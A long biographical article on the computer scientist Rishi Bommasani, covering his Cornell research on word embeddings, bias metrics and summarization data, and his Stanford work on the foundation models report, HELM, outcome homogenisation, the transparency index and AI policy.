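# Rishi Bommasani: his career from Cornell language research to Stanford and AI policy

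## Who is Rishi Bommasani, and what did he work on at Cornell?

Rishi Bommasani is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects society and the economy. He is a senior research scholar at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), and in November 2026 he co-founded the non-profit research organisation STABL. His first papers were about word meanings and word order. He was later lead author of the 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", and he has since advised governments on AI law.

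### Training

Bommasani studied at Cornell University for a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science (2016–19) and a master's in computer science (2019–20), according to an older version of his website. He earned a degree *magna cum laude*, a departmental prize for academic excellence and leadership, and several teaching awards, according to the biographical sketch in his master's thesis, *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2020). He also organised reading groups and a research night for undergraduates.

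His adviser for both degrees was Claire Cardie, a senior researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They taught a course together in autumn 2019. In his thesis, Bommasani thanks her for letting him follow his own ideas, including the mistaken ones. He also thanks two other Cornell teachers, whose subjects the thesis combines. Bobby Kleinberg, his minor adviser, works on algorithms, and Marty van Schijndel introduced him to psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language.

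He was also one of the first students of Arzoo Katiyar, who has since died. With her and Cardie he wrote a 2019 workshop paper on programs that read a document and decide how each person or group in it feels about each event. Their method described each event numerically, using its recorded attributes and its participants. According to the abstract on his Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) author page, *Rishi Bommasani*, the method beat the best earlier results by at least 2.3 points on the standard accuracy score.

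Bommasani spent two summers working under Kelly Davis at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In the first, he worked on programs that summarise text. Most of the idea for his first conference paper, which he wrote with Davis and Cardie, came from the second.

### Fixed and changing word vectors

A language model is a program that learns to predict words by training on large amounts of text, and people can then use it for many other tasks. The program has to turn words into numbers. The older method, static word embedding, gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, regardless of where the word occurs. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) were the best-known collections of these vectors. Words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, so researchers can measure how close two words are in meaning by the angle between their vectors.

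This scheme handles words with several meanings badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "bank", which has the same vector in a static collection whether the sentence is about withdrawing money or sitting by a river. ELMo, in 2018, and Google's BERT, in 2018–19, removed this restriction by reading the whole sentence and computing a contextualised representation, a vector for the word that changes with the words around it. The Stanford AI Lab says the change brought significant improvements on virtually every task in the field.

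It also left unused many of the tools researchers had spent years building to examine static embeddings, including lists of word pairs with human ratings of similarity and formulas for detecting social bias. These tools all require one vector per word, but BERT produces a new one every time the word appears. Researchers who wanted to understand BERT mostly began inventing new techniques.

### Turning BERT back into a word list

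Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, did the opposite, converting the new contextual vectors into the older static kind. They sampled sentences containing a given word from English Wikipedia and ran each one through the model. BERT splits some words into pieces, so they first averaged the vectors for the pieces. Then they averaged the word's vectors across all the sentences to get one fixed vector. Stanford's course on language understanding teaches the method, with a handout that shows "kitten" split into "kit" and "ten".

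For example, if each vector had only two numbers, the model might return (0.9, 0.1) for "bank" in a sentence about a loan, (0.2, 0.8) in one about a river and (0.7, 0.3) in one about a cashier. The first numbers average to (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.6 and the second to (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.4, so the single vector for "bank" is (0.6, 0.4). Averaging made it possible to use the old tests, but it again blended two meanings, a problem BERT had solved.

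The researchers also tried taking the largest or smallest number in each position, and giving the model the word without a sentence. Averaging over sentences worked best. The procedure involves no further training, so any property of the resulting vectors must come from the model and not from the conversion.

They checked the vectors on four datasets holding 4,917 word pairs. For each dataset they ranked the pairs by the closeness of their vectors and compared that ranking with the one people had given, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Some of the scores, rounded, were these:

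| Vectors | Sentences sampled | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | – | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| GloVe | – | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 10,000 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.457 | 0.304 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 100,000 | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.501 | 0.349 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 1 million | 0.724 | 0.705 | 0.513 | 0.395 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 1 million | 0.777 | 0.730 | 0.524 | 0.428 |

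Using more sentences improved the results on every dataset. With 10,000 sentences spread across about two thousand words, the smaller BERT still scored below Word2Vec on three of the four datasets, but with a million it scored higher on all four. The comparison is somewhat favorable to BERT, because BERT produces vectors at each of its layers and the table uses whichever layer scored best on each dataset. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test using the same layer for every dataset. The larger BERT still beat both older collections on every dataset. The smaller one, at its first layer and with 500,000 sentences, scored just below Word2Vec on the verb dataset (0.355 against 0.364).

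The team tested nine versions of five models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT). The results did not match the models' reputations. GPT-2's vectors scored only about 0.52 to 0.53 on RG65, well below Word2Vec, while DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT, beat the smaller BERT on three of the four datasets. The researchers could not explain why taking word vectors from BERT worked so well, given that BERT had learned from about 3.3 billion words or word pieces and GloVe from 6 billion.

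Bommasani and his colleagues had good evidence that their averaged vectors could replace Word2Vec, but less evidence that the vectors could be used to understand BERT itself. They left open whether the vectors were reliable proxies for the original model. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) recounts Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that static embeddings can account for less than 5% of the variation in BERT's vectors. Averaging therefore discards most of what BERT does with context.

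### Measures of bias that disagree

Fixed vectors also let the team apply existing formulas for social bias, such as whether the vectors for professions lie closer to those for male or female words. One formula, by Bolukbasi and others, finds a single "gender direction" in the vectors and measures how far each profession leans along it. Another, by Garg and others, compares a profession's distance from the average male word with its distance from the average female word. A third, by Manzini and others, averages a profession's closeness to the representative words of every group, which allows more than two groups.

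The researchers computed 3,542 bias scores, covering gender, race and religion. The formulas gave different amounts of bias and even ranked the vectors differently. In one comparison on gender and professions, the smaller RoBERTa had the highest bias of all eleven sets of vectors by Manzini's formula (0.855) and the lowest by a version of Garg's (0.008). Within BERT, bias on religion rose from layer 2 to layer 8 by one measure, fell by another and stayed roughly level by a third.

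This result has held up better than the similarity scores because it does not depend on the averaged vectors representing BERT faithfully. Whatever the vectors represent, formulas meant to measure the same bias in them should at least rank them alike. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether a procedure for removing bias had worked, because bias could not be measured reliably before or after it. They also warned that a low score does not mean an absence of bias. Their word lists covered only two genders, two religions and three racial groups, and reflected American norms.

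### Why he did it, and what came after

Bommasani explained the paper's origins in a 2022 Stanford podcast interview with the linguist Christopher Potts. One motive came from theoretical computer science, where a "reduction" turns a new problem into one already solved. Researchers had already spent years working on static embeddings, and he saw no reason to start again. He credited his taste for simple methods to Cardie and to the example of the Princeton researcher Danqi Chen.

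The other motive came from outside computer science. Ted Underwood, a scholar of English and computing, had written that he could not get BERT to do anything useful for his research, and Bommasani had heard the social scientist Sudeep Bhatia speak at Cornell about using word vectors in psychology. People in such fields had only just learned to work with fixed vectors when NLP moved to models like BERT. A table of fixed word vectors derived from BERT would let them keep using the methods they had learned. In 2022, Bommasani added that anyone building tools for another discipline should make sure that people there want them, which he had not clearly understood when he did the work.

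He also acknowledged the paper's weaknesses to the Stanford audience. He said later work had suggested that word-similarity tests may overstate the method's advantage over other ways of building word vectors. The table above contains only results from such tests. Others had improved the method by making choices he had avoided, such as processing the vectors after averaging. He mentioned a paper by Jaggi and others, most likely Gupta and Jaggi (2021), who used a contextual model to train static vectors instead of averaging its output, and reported better quality than earlier conversions. He said he might now cite other papers in preference to his own, though he thought the core method was much the same.

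Other researchers have used the averaging step in their own work. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, a 2021 paper, applies its three ways of combining vectors to compare contextual models with static ones. *One Word Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, removes the need for a large collection of sentences by using a single short prompt, such as "meaning: dog", and one pass through the model.

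### Summaries and word order

The second paper of 2020 measured the data that models learn from instead of the models themselves. Programs learn to summarise by imitating datasets of documents paired with summaries. Most of these datasets came from the web, and nobody had checked them. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets* (Bommasani and Cardie, 2020) scored ten popular ones on five properties: compression, similarity of topic, originality of wording, repetition and coherence. Compression is one minus the ratio of the summary's length to the document's, so a 50-word summary of a 500-word article scores 0.9.

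Some datasets were poorly suited to their usual purpose. Researchers used a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles to train programs to summarise in their own words, but its summaries scored second-lowest of the ten datasets for original wording. Bommasani and Cardie also read 400 examples with extreme scores for compression or originality. In one, from the discussion site Reddit, the entire summary of a post about a neglected dog was the word "Onions". They estimated that at least 8% of the examples were poor in eight of the ten datasets, and at least 20% in the Reddit collection. These estimates are based on forty examples per dataset and on judgements that the researchers called subjective, though they published the list of examples so that others could check.

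In a master's thesis finished in August 2020, Bommasani questioned the common but rarely stated assumption that a computer should receive a sentence's words in the order a person wrote them. Grammar can link words that are far apart. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the word "fell" belongs with "horse", five places earlier, and such distances are hard for both people and programs. Bommasani treated shortening these links as a mathematical problem with three versions. The goal is to minimise the total length of all the links in a sentence, the length of the longest link, or the largest number of links that cross any one gap between neighbouring words.

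English already does fairly well by these standards. In a set of customer reviews, the links in a sentence had a total length of about 50 places on average, compared with 147 when he shuffled the words at random. The best rearrangement reduced the average total to 34.

To test whether shorter links between words help a program, he ran each sentence through the language model ELMo in its normal order, rearranged the resulting vectors, and trained a small classifier on the rearranged sequence. He didn't give ELMo scrambled sentences directly because a model trained on normal English handles them badly, and retraining one for each new order would have been too expensive. On four of five classification tasks, at least one new order worked better than ordinary English order. The best orders were often compromises that kept part of the original arrangement.

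The gains were small. On three of the four tasks, they amounted to about three test items each, out of 378, 500 and 1,000, and chance could produce differences of that size when six optimised orders are compared. The fourth gain, about 20 sentences in 2,210, was a little more substantial. Bommasani noted that no single order was reliably best. Random shuffling did surprisingly little harm, lowering scores by at most two percentage points, presumably because ELMo had already processed each sentence in its original order and stored much of the necessary information in the vectors.

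He had presented an earlier version of the work at a student workshop in 2019, reporting a gain of two percentage points over the previous best result on one of these tasks, telling subjective sentences about films from objective ones. In the thesis he used a stricter comparison, the same system with the words left in English order, and the gain on that task was only 0.3 points. He began his doctorate at Stanford in autumn 2020 with a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation.

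## How did he come to lead the foundation models report, and what did he do at CRFM?

Bommasani's doctoral advisers at Stanford were Percy Liang, who works on machine learning and language, and Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist who has applied language software to social science questions. Within months Bommasani had joined a project to train large language models, and the group that formed around it went on to found the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). He has since completed his doctorate. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World* (2025), he said that his work since 2020 had moved from building and evaluating AI to governing it.

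### Mistral

In the winter of 2020–21, the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré proposed that the university build its own version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Liang took up the idea. His student Siddharth Karamcheti and Laurel Orr, a postdoctoral researcher with Ré, led the work, and Bommasani joined later. The team named the project Mistral. It is unrelated to the French company Mistral AI, which was founded in 2023.

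The team expected reproducing GPT-2, whose versions ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to be an easy warm-up. In April 2022, Bommasani told Stanford's podcast that it had taken six or seven months and that they were still working on the largest version. The 124-million-parameter model trained well from several random starting points. At 355 million parameters, numbers inside the model suddenly grew out of control in some runs, and its predictions became very poor. The researchers later realised that the smaller model would have failed in the same way if they had trained it for longer.

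To save memory, they had stored most numbers in a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above about 65,500. Stanford CRFM (2021) traced the crashes to attention, the step in which a model compares words by multiplying long lists of numbers and adding up the results. Some of the sums were too big for the format. Adjusting the training settings did not help. The team found a solution in code from EleutherAI, an online research collective, which used a software library that did this one calculation in 32 bits by default. Nvidia's code also scaled the numbers down before the calculation, by more in the deeper layers. The Stanford team adopted both fixes. Bommasani said in 2022 that almost no published paper mentioned the problem and that nobody had a principled explanation for it.

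In August 2021 the team released its code, the records of its failed runs and ten trained models, five of each size. It had saved 610 copies of each model during training so that others could study how the models developed. In the announcement, the team presented Mistral as a way to make such models easier to study and played down any wish to build the biggest. Bommasani was later franker that the original goal was GPT-3, a model about 500 times larger than any in the release.

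### From one-page summaries to a 26-section report

Mistral's lasting result was probably the network of people it brought together. Researchers in law, medicine and political science also wanted to study these models, and in March 2021 they formed an informal community with the computer scientists. Its members soon found gaps in what they knew about one another's subjects. Liang asked each group for a one-page summary of its area. By Bommasani's account nobody kept to one page, and over the summer the summaries grew into a book-length report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) covers the models' capabilities, applications, technology and social effects in 26 sections. More than 100 people from ten departments took part.

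Bommasani is listed first on the report, but according to the statement of contributions, Liang started it and conceived its framing and structure. The two led the writing together, and Drew Hudson made the figures. Bommasani said his main task was to hold the sections to a common standard and find the links between them. He also pushed each group to write about foundation models rather than AI in general. Christopher Potts, who led the philosophy section, said he would have expected such a project to run years late.

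The authors defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, meaning the exercises come from the data and need no human labels. BERT, for example, learned by filling gaps in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". Developers can then adapt the model by training it further on a smaller dataset or, with GPT-3, by describing a task in words. The authors acknowledged that the underlying technology was decades old, but they thought its scale and reach were new.

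They organised their argument around two ideas. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training without anyone building it in. Homogenisation, in the report's sense, means that more and more applications rest on the same methods. The authors traced both through three periods:

| Period | What emerges from training | What applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to do a task | A learning algorithm |
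| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features used to make predictions | A model design |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | New abilities, such as doing a task from a written prompt | The model itself |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned that a flaw in a shared model can pass to everything developers build on it, and that nobody can be sure where the flaws are because nobody designed the model's abilities directly. It also warned that only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, and it proposed public computing facilities for universities.

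The new name resulted from several weeks of debate and a tournament open to everyone at the centre. The candidates included "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". "Language model" was too narrow for a class that included models of images and proteins. The authors rejected "general-purpose model", which is close to the term later used in EU law, because it did not convey that the models were unfinished and needed adapting.

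### The reception

Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) described the launch of the report and of CRFM as academics "sounding a warning", but many AI researchers saw it as promotion. In December 2020, Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. People were still upset about this when Liang and Bommasani held a workshop at Stanford in August 2021.

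Much of the argument was about the name "foundation models". Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, wrote that programmers can rely almost completely on a real foundation, such as an operating system, whereas these models failed erratically. One had mistaken an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" for an iPod. Marcus and Davis asked why Bommasani and his coauthors had called the models a foundation when they admitted that they did not understand its quality. The Berkeley computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, liked the idea of training a large general model and then adapting it, which his own group had done in 2014, but he objected to the suggestion that language models could be the basis of all AI research. He believed that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, and he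 called models without that grounding "castles in the air".

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) replied that a foundation is only the part that builders lay first, and can be a bad one. They had avoided "foundational" because it implied that the models supplied the basic principles of AI, which they did not believe. They also pointed out that some foundation models already learned from images and video. This answers the literal criticism, and Malik had allowed that he might be attacking a stronger claim than the authors intended. It does less to change what the word suggests, since someone who has not read the explanation will probably imagine a foundation as something solid.

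Others thought the name would bury earlier criticism. Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, said in Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would miss the history of Gebru's dismissal. Blodgett and Madaio (2021) also noted in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* that the new term described existing kinds of model. Bommasani and Liang acknowledged the danger and said writers should supply the history. They added that the name made existing criticisms more serious, because a defect matters more in a model that so much else depends on. The report's opening page does cite the 2021 paper on language-model risks by Emily Bender, Gebru and others.

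A related complaint was that the report treated the models as inevitable. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name "foundation models" a brilliant "PR stunt" for this reason, in a tweet that Marcus and Davis quote. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to the workshop's questions. Bommasani and Liang wrote that the models' current trajectory was "not inevitable", and that they wanted to change how developers gathered data and how far large companies controlled the field. In 2022 Bommasani added that "inevitable" was an odd word for things that already existed. But the models' existence does not settle Bender's question, which was whether institutions could decline to use them. The report contains material for both sides, since Bommasani and his co-authors expected "widespread deployment" but also wanted universities to help decide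 which uses to prohibit outright.

Critics also thought Stanford was too close to the technology industry. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI compared industry control of AI research with the doctors who endorsed cigarettes in the 1950s. Marcus and Davis feared that Stanford's influence would draw attention away from other approaches, and Malik urged universities to back many approaches at once. In the 2022 interview, Bommasani accepted that Stanford was in some ways closer to Google than to poorer universities. He said no particular funding had led to the report, and that its authors could have made this clear. He also said they had left out other approaches deliberately, because the report was never a survey of all AI.

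He was frustrated that critics seldom quoted the report and overlooked its long discussion of harms. That may be fair about the argument on Twitter, but Marcus and Davis quote the report repeatedly. Some of their technical objections are out of date, such as that the models were poor at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. Later models can do both.

### Society lead

Bommasani helped to build and organise CRFM and became its society lead. He still had that title in August 2025, according to a press item on his HAI page. *Rishi Bommasani*, a profile from Stanford's RegLab, which works on law and regulation, describes his subject as the societal impact of AI, especially foundation models. The abstract of his May 2023 talk, Princeton's *The Societal Impact of Foundation Model* (2023), divides the work into two parts. The first aimed to make the models more transparent through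 public reporting, and included HELM, a system for testing language models, and Ecosystem Graphs, a record of how datasets, models and products depend on one another. The second studied the harms that could follow when many organisations use the same models.

The job also led him to consider who should have access to a model. He told the Stanford students in 2022 that there were many options between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one. He favoured starting with trusted researchers and expanding access in stages. That year he, Liang, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the political scientist Rob Reich wrote a proposal for shared norms on releasing models.

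### HELM

In the same interview, Bommasani predicted that researchers would soon judge models on a mixture of accuracy, robustness, fairness and efficiency. He was already helping to build such a test. Liang, Bommasani and Tony Lee led a large team on *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM.

HELM works like a grid. Each row is a scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about English encyclopedia articles. Each column is one of seven kinds of measurement: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. With 16 core scenarios, the grid had 112 cells, and the team could measure 98 of them, or 87.5%. They drew up the full range of possible tests before choosing which to run, so that readers could see what was missing, and they listed the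 gaps they thought most urgent.

The team tested 30 models under the same conditions. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests, and some well-known models had no scenario in common, so nobody could compare them directly. The average model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96%.

The 2022 scores are now historical, since newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The framework outlasted the original tests, and Liang, Bommasani and others later produced HELM Lite, a smaller collection of tests that focuses on what models can do.

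### Outcome homogenisation

The 2021 report described shared models as a risk but did not measure it. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had shown mathematically that a group of decision-makers can make worse choices overall if they all rely on one algorithm, even when that algorithm is the most accurate option for each of them alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. An applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects can try elsewhere, but one whom every employer's software rejects may not find work at all. They named this pattern outcome homogenisation and proposed a way to measure it:

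ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

The expected share is the systems' failure rates multiplied together. Suppose three systems each fail 10% of people. By chance, all three would fail the same 0.1% of people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three actually fail the same 1% of people, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The highest possible ratio depends on the failure rates. It is 100 in this example, if all three systems fail the same 10% of people, but only 4 for three systems that each fail half of people. Comparisons are therefore safest between groups of systems with similar failure rates.

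The researchers first tested whether sharing training data raises the ratio. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained a separate model for each of several predictions, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people or from different people drawn from the same source. Sharing generally raised the ratio, with some exceptions, partly because cases where every model fails are rare and their number is unstable. Error rates were almost identical either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so a fairness test that compares only group averages could miss people whom every model fails.

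The report's central worry about shared models got only partial support from its first test. The team built programs to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, basing some on OpenAI's image model CLIP and training others from scratch. The programs trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those that shared CLIP, the opposite of what the team had expected. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that the programs trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the small photograph collection, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others to avoid. For both images and text, programs that left the shared model unchanged and added only a simple classifier had more homogeneous failures than programs that retrained the whole model.

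That study used models the researchers had trained themselves. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Three systems competed at each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text is positive or negative. On all eleven datasets, all three systems failed together more often than chance predicted. Four of the datasets show how much the ratio can vary; the expected rates and ratios follow from the published error rates:

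| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All fail, expected | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| YELP (text) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% | 9 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% | about 260 |

A high ratio does not prove that shared components caused the failures, because some recordings may be harder than others and make every system more likely to fail. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for this, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another or for a person. For example, they easily labelled the sample faces that every system got wrong.

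They also found that progress did little for the people whom every system failed. When a system improved, on average only 10% of the errors it corrected were cases that both competitors also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's text system corrected 303 errors on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, none of them on cases that both competitors had failed. In a separate test on skin disease, models agreed more often, whether right or wrong, on images of darker skin. Dermatologists agreed more than the models did overall, but their agreement did not vary with skin tone.

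The 2022 paper's experiments left open whether the same thing happened in real hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics' models used the results to recommend them or not. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than chance would produce. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications each to bring that share below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In a simulation in which everyone applied everywhere, each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model.

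The records also showed larger racial differences at some positions than in the overall average. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the ratio was below that threshold by a statistically significant margin. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race. The researchers did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so they could not say which rejections were mistakes.

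Employers can now use large language models for the same task. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of such models in hiring, notes that the 2022 experiments did not specifically examine these models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers simulated job markets in which firms rank applicants with the same language model or different ones. Different models tended to make the same mistakes, so employers who choose different models may still reject the same people.

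## How did he move from evaluating models to advising governments?

Bommasani told Stanford HAI in September 2025 that building the most advanced models had become too expensive for universities, but he thought AI still needed academic leadership, so he looked for ways to connect AI researchers with policymakers. Asked which of his work had mattered most, he named the 2021 foundation models report and his direct work with officials in Europe and the United States. He said the report's framework had become central to the EU's AI Act and to President Biden's executive order on AI. On his website, he also credits a report he wrote for California with having "led to the first US laws on frontier AI", meaning the most capable models.

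He moved into policy gradually. His first policy studies, in 2023, used much the same method as HELM. He and his colleagues drew up a list of criteria, scored every company on them and published the results.

### Scoring companies against a draft law

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The next day, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues reported in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023) that companies largely did not meet the draft's requirements. Kevin Klyman, a researcher at CRFM, became one of Bommasani's most regular co-authors.

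The team found 22 requirements for providers of foundation models in the draft and chose the 12 that outsiders could check from public information. These covered data, computing resources, the model itself and its release. The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, so a perfect score was 48. The two lead authors graded ten providers separately, with substantial agreement, and settled the final scores with their colleagues.

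The open model BLOOM scored highest, with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) reported that Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 12. Developers of open models did well on data and computing, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points, but they could not easily track what people did with a model after downloading it. Google, which controlled access to its model, earned 11 of 12 points for deployment. Many companies did badly on copyright, energy use, risk reduction and testing. Klyman told Axios that his main concern was that companies often did not disclose how well their safeguards worked.

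Bommasani and his colleagues argued that compliance was feasible because a company that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of BLOOM's developers, on every requirement would have scored 42. But they had left out some of the most demanding requirements because nobody outside the companies could check them, so complying with the whole draft would have been harder than the scores suggested. The study is also better evidence of what companies disclosed than of how they behaved, and its scales were the researchers' own interpretation of a draft that did not explain how to measure compliance.

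### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In October 2023 Bommasani and Klyman launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader test that did not depend on any one law. Their main co-authors were Shayne Longpre of MIT, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, and Nestor Maslej, Betty Xiong and Percy Liang of Stanford.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if a company discloses particular information, such as the wages it pays for data labour. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

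| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The team's search of public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Reports from seven companies, the team's own search for six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), whose first author is Alexander Wan, gives the average as 40. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 41.

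The averages are hard to compare. From 2024 the team invited companies to submit information, which let them fill gaps. In 2025 it replaced some indicators, made others stricter, and added four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) whose scores averaged only 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for a good part of the fall from 58. Some earlier participants also dropped sharply, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

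Some supporters of open models, including Nathan Lambert and Stella Biderman, argued on EleutherAI's blog that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product rather than transparency. Lambert (2023) took transparency to mean "openness in good faith" and argued that the index defined it in a way that suited technology companies. A research group that publishes its data and code but has no customers may have little to report about how customers use its models.

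Bommasani's later work offers a reply by treating openness and transparency as related but different. In every part of the 2025 index, the five companies that released their models' weights outscored the eight that did not. Yet three of those five, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, finished in the bottom half. Someone who downloads a model may still not know what data it was trained on. This is a good argument against treating published weights as enough, but it does not fully answer Lambert and his co-authors, because a company can earn many points by describing a closed product thoroughly.

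### Marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. Other people can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer cannot monitor how they use it. In October 2023 an executive order from President Biden called for a study of the benefits and risks of publishing weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, was responsible for the study.

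Bommasani helped organise a private workshop on the subject with officials from the White House and NTIA. He and Kapoor were the lead authors on the paper that followed, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which had 26 authors from 17 organisations. The paper proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models and older tools such as search engines.

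Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 would-be fraudsters succeed with the tools they already have, and 12 succeed when they can also download an open model. The marginal risk is the difference, 2 in 1,000. An experiment showing only that a model can write a convincing scam email cannot establish this figure, because it has no comparison group.

Bommasani, Kapoor, Klyman, Longpre and others made the same case to NTIA in a formal comment led by researchers at Stanford and Princeton. The agency largely accepted it. In its final report, in July 2024, NTIA based its policy recommendations on marginal risks and benefits. It counted a risk as marginal only if open models posed more of it than closed models, smaller AI models and non-AI technologies did. It also added a comparison with open models already in circulation, which was not in the definition in Bommasani's comment. This comparison matters because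 restricting a new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available.

A footnote in NTIA's report quotes 17 comments in favour of focusing on marginal risk. Bommasani's is the second, and he also signed the first, from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, according to Stanford CRFM's publication list. The footnote also cites the paper by Kapoor and Bommasani. His statement that the work informed NTIA's report is therefore accurate, but many others asked the agency to take this approach, including Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them.

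A serious weakness of marginal risk is that the evidence may come too late. A regulator that waits for proof of added harm will tend to favour release, but researchers mostly study models that companies have already released, so they may be able to prove that a model is dangerous only when nobody can withdraw it. NTIA acknowledged this problem. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes it as calling the measurement of marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult".

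Bommasani and his co-authors answered this in their 2025 report for California. They still recommended assessing marginal risk, but they argued that evidence should include simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and lessons from other industries. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do. This approach removes the need to wait for an accident, but it works only if someone runs the tests before release and the government can see the results, which companies often do not publish.

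### "Foundation model" in law

Stanford's term "foundation model" entered the drafts of the EU AI Act. The Parliament's text of June 2023, the first formal EU position to cover these models, used it. Spain, which then held the EU Council presidency, also used it in a proposal that November, described in Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". Bommasani, Hau and colleagues pointed out this change in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) and noted that the definition had stayed close to the one in the 2021 report. The Act's definition describes a model that can do "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into many products, and it mentions large amounts of data and self-supervised training. Bommasani's claim about the Act is therefore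 correct about the concept but not the name.

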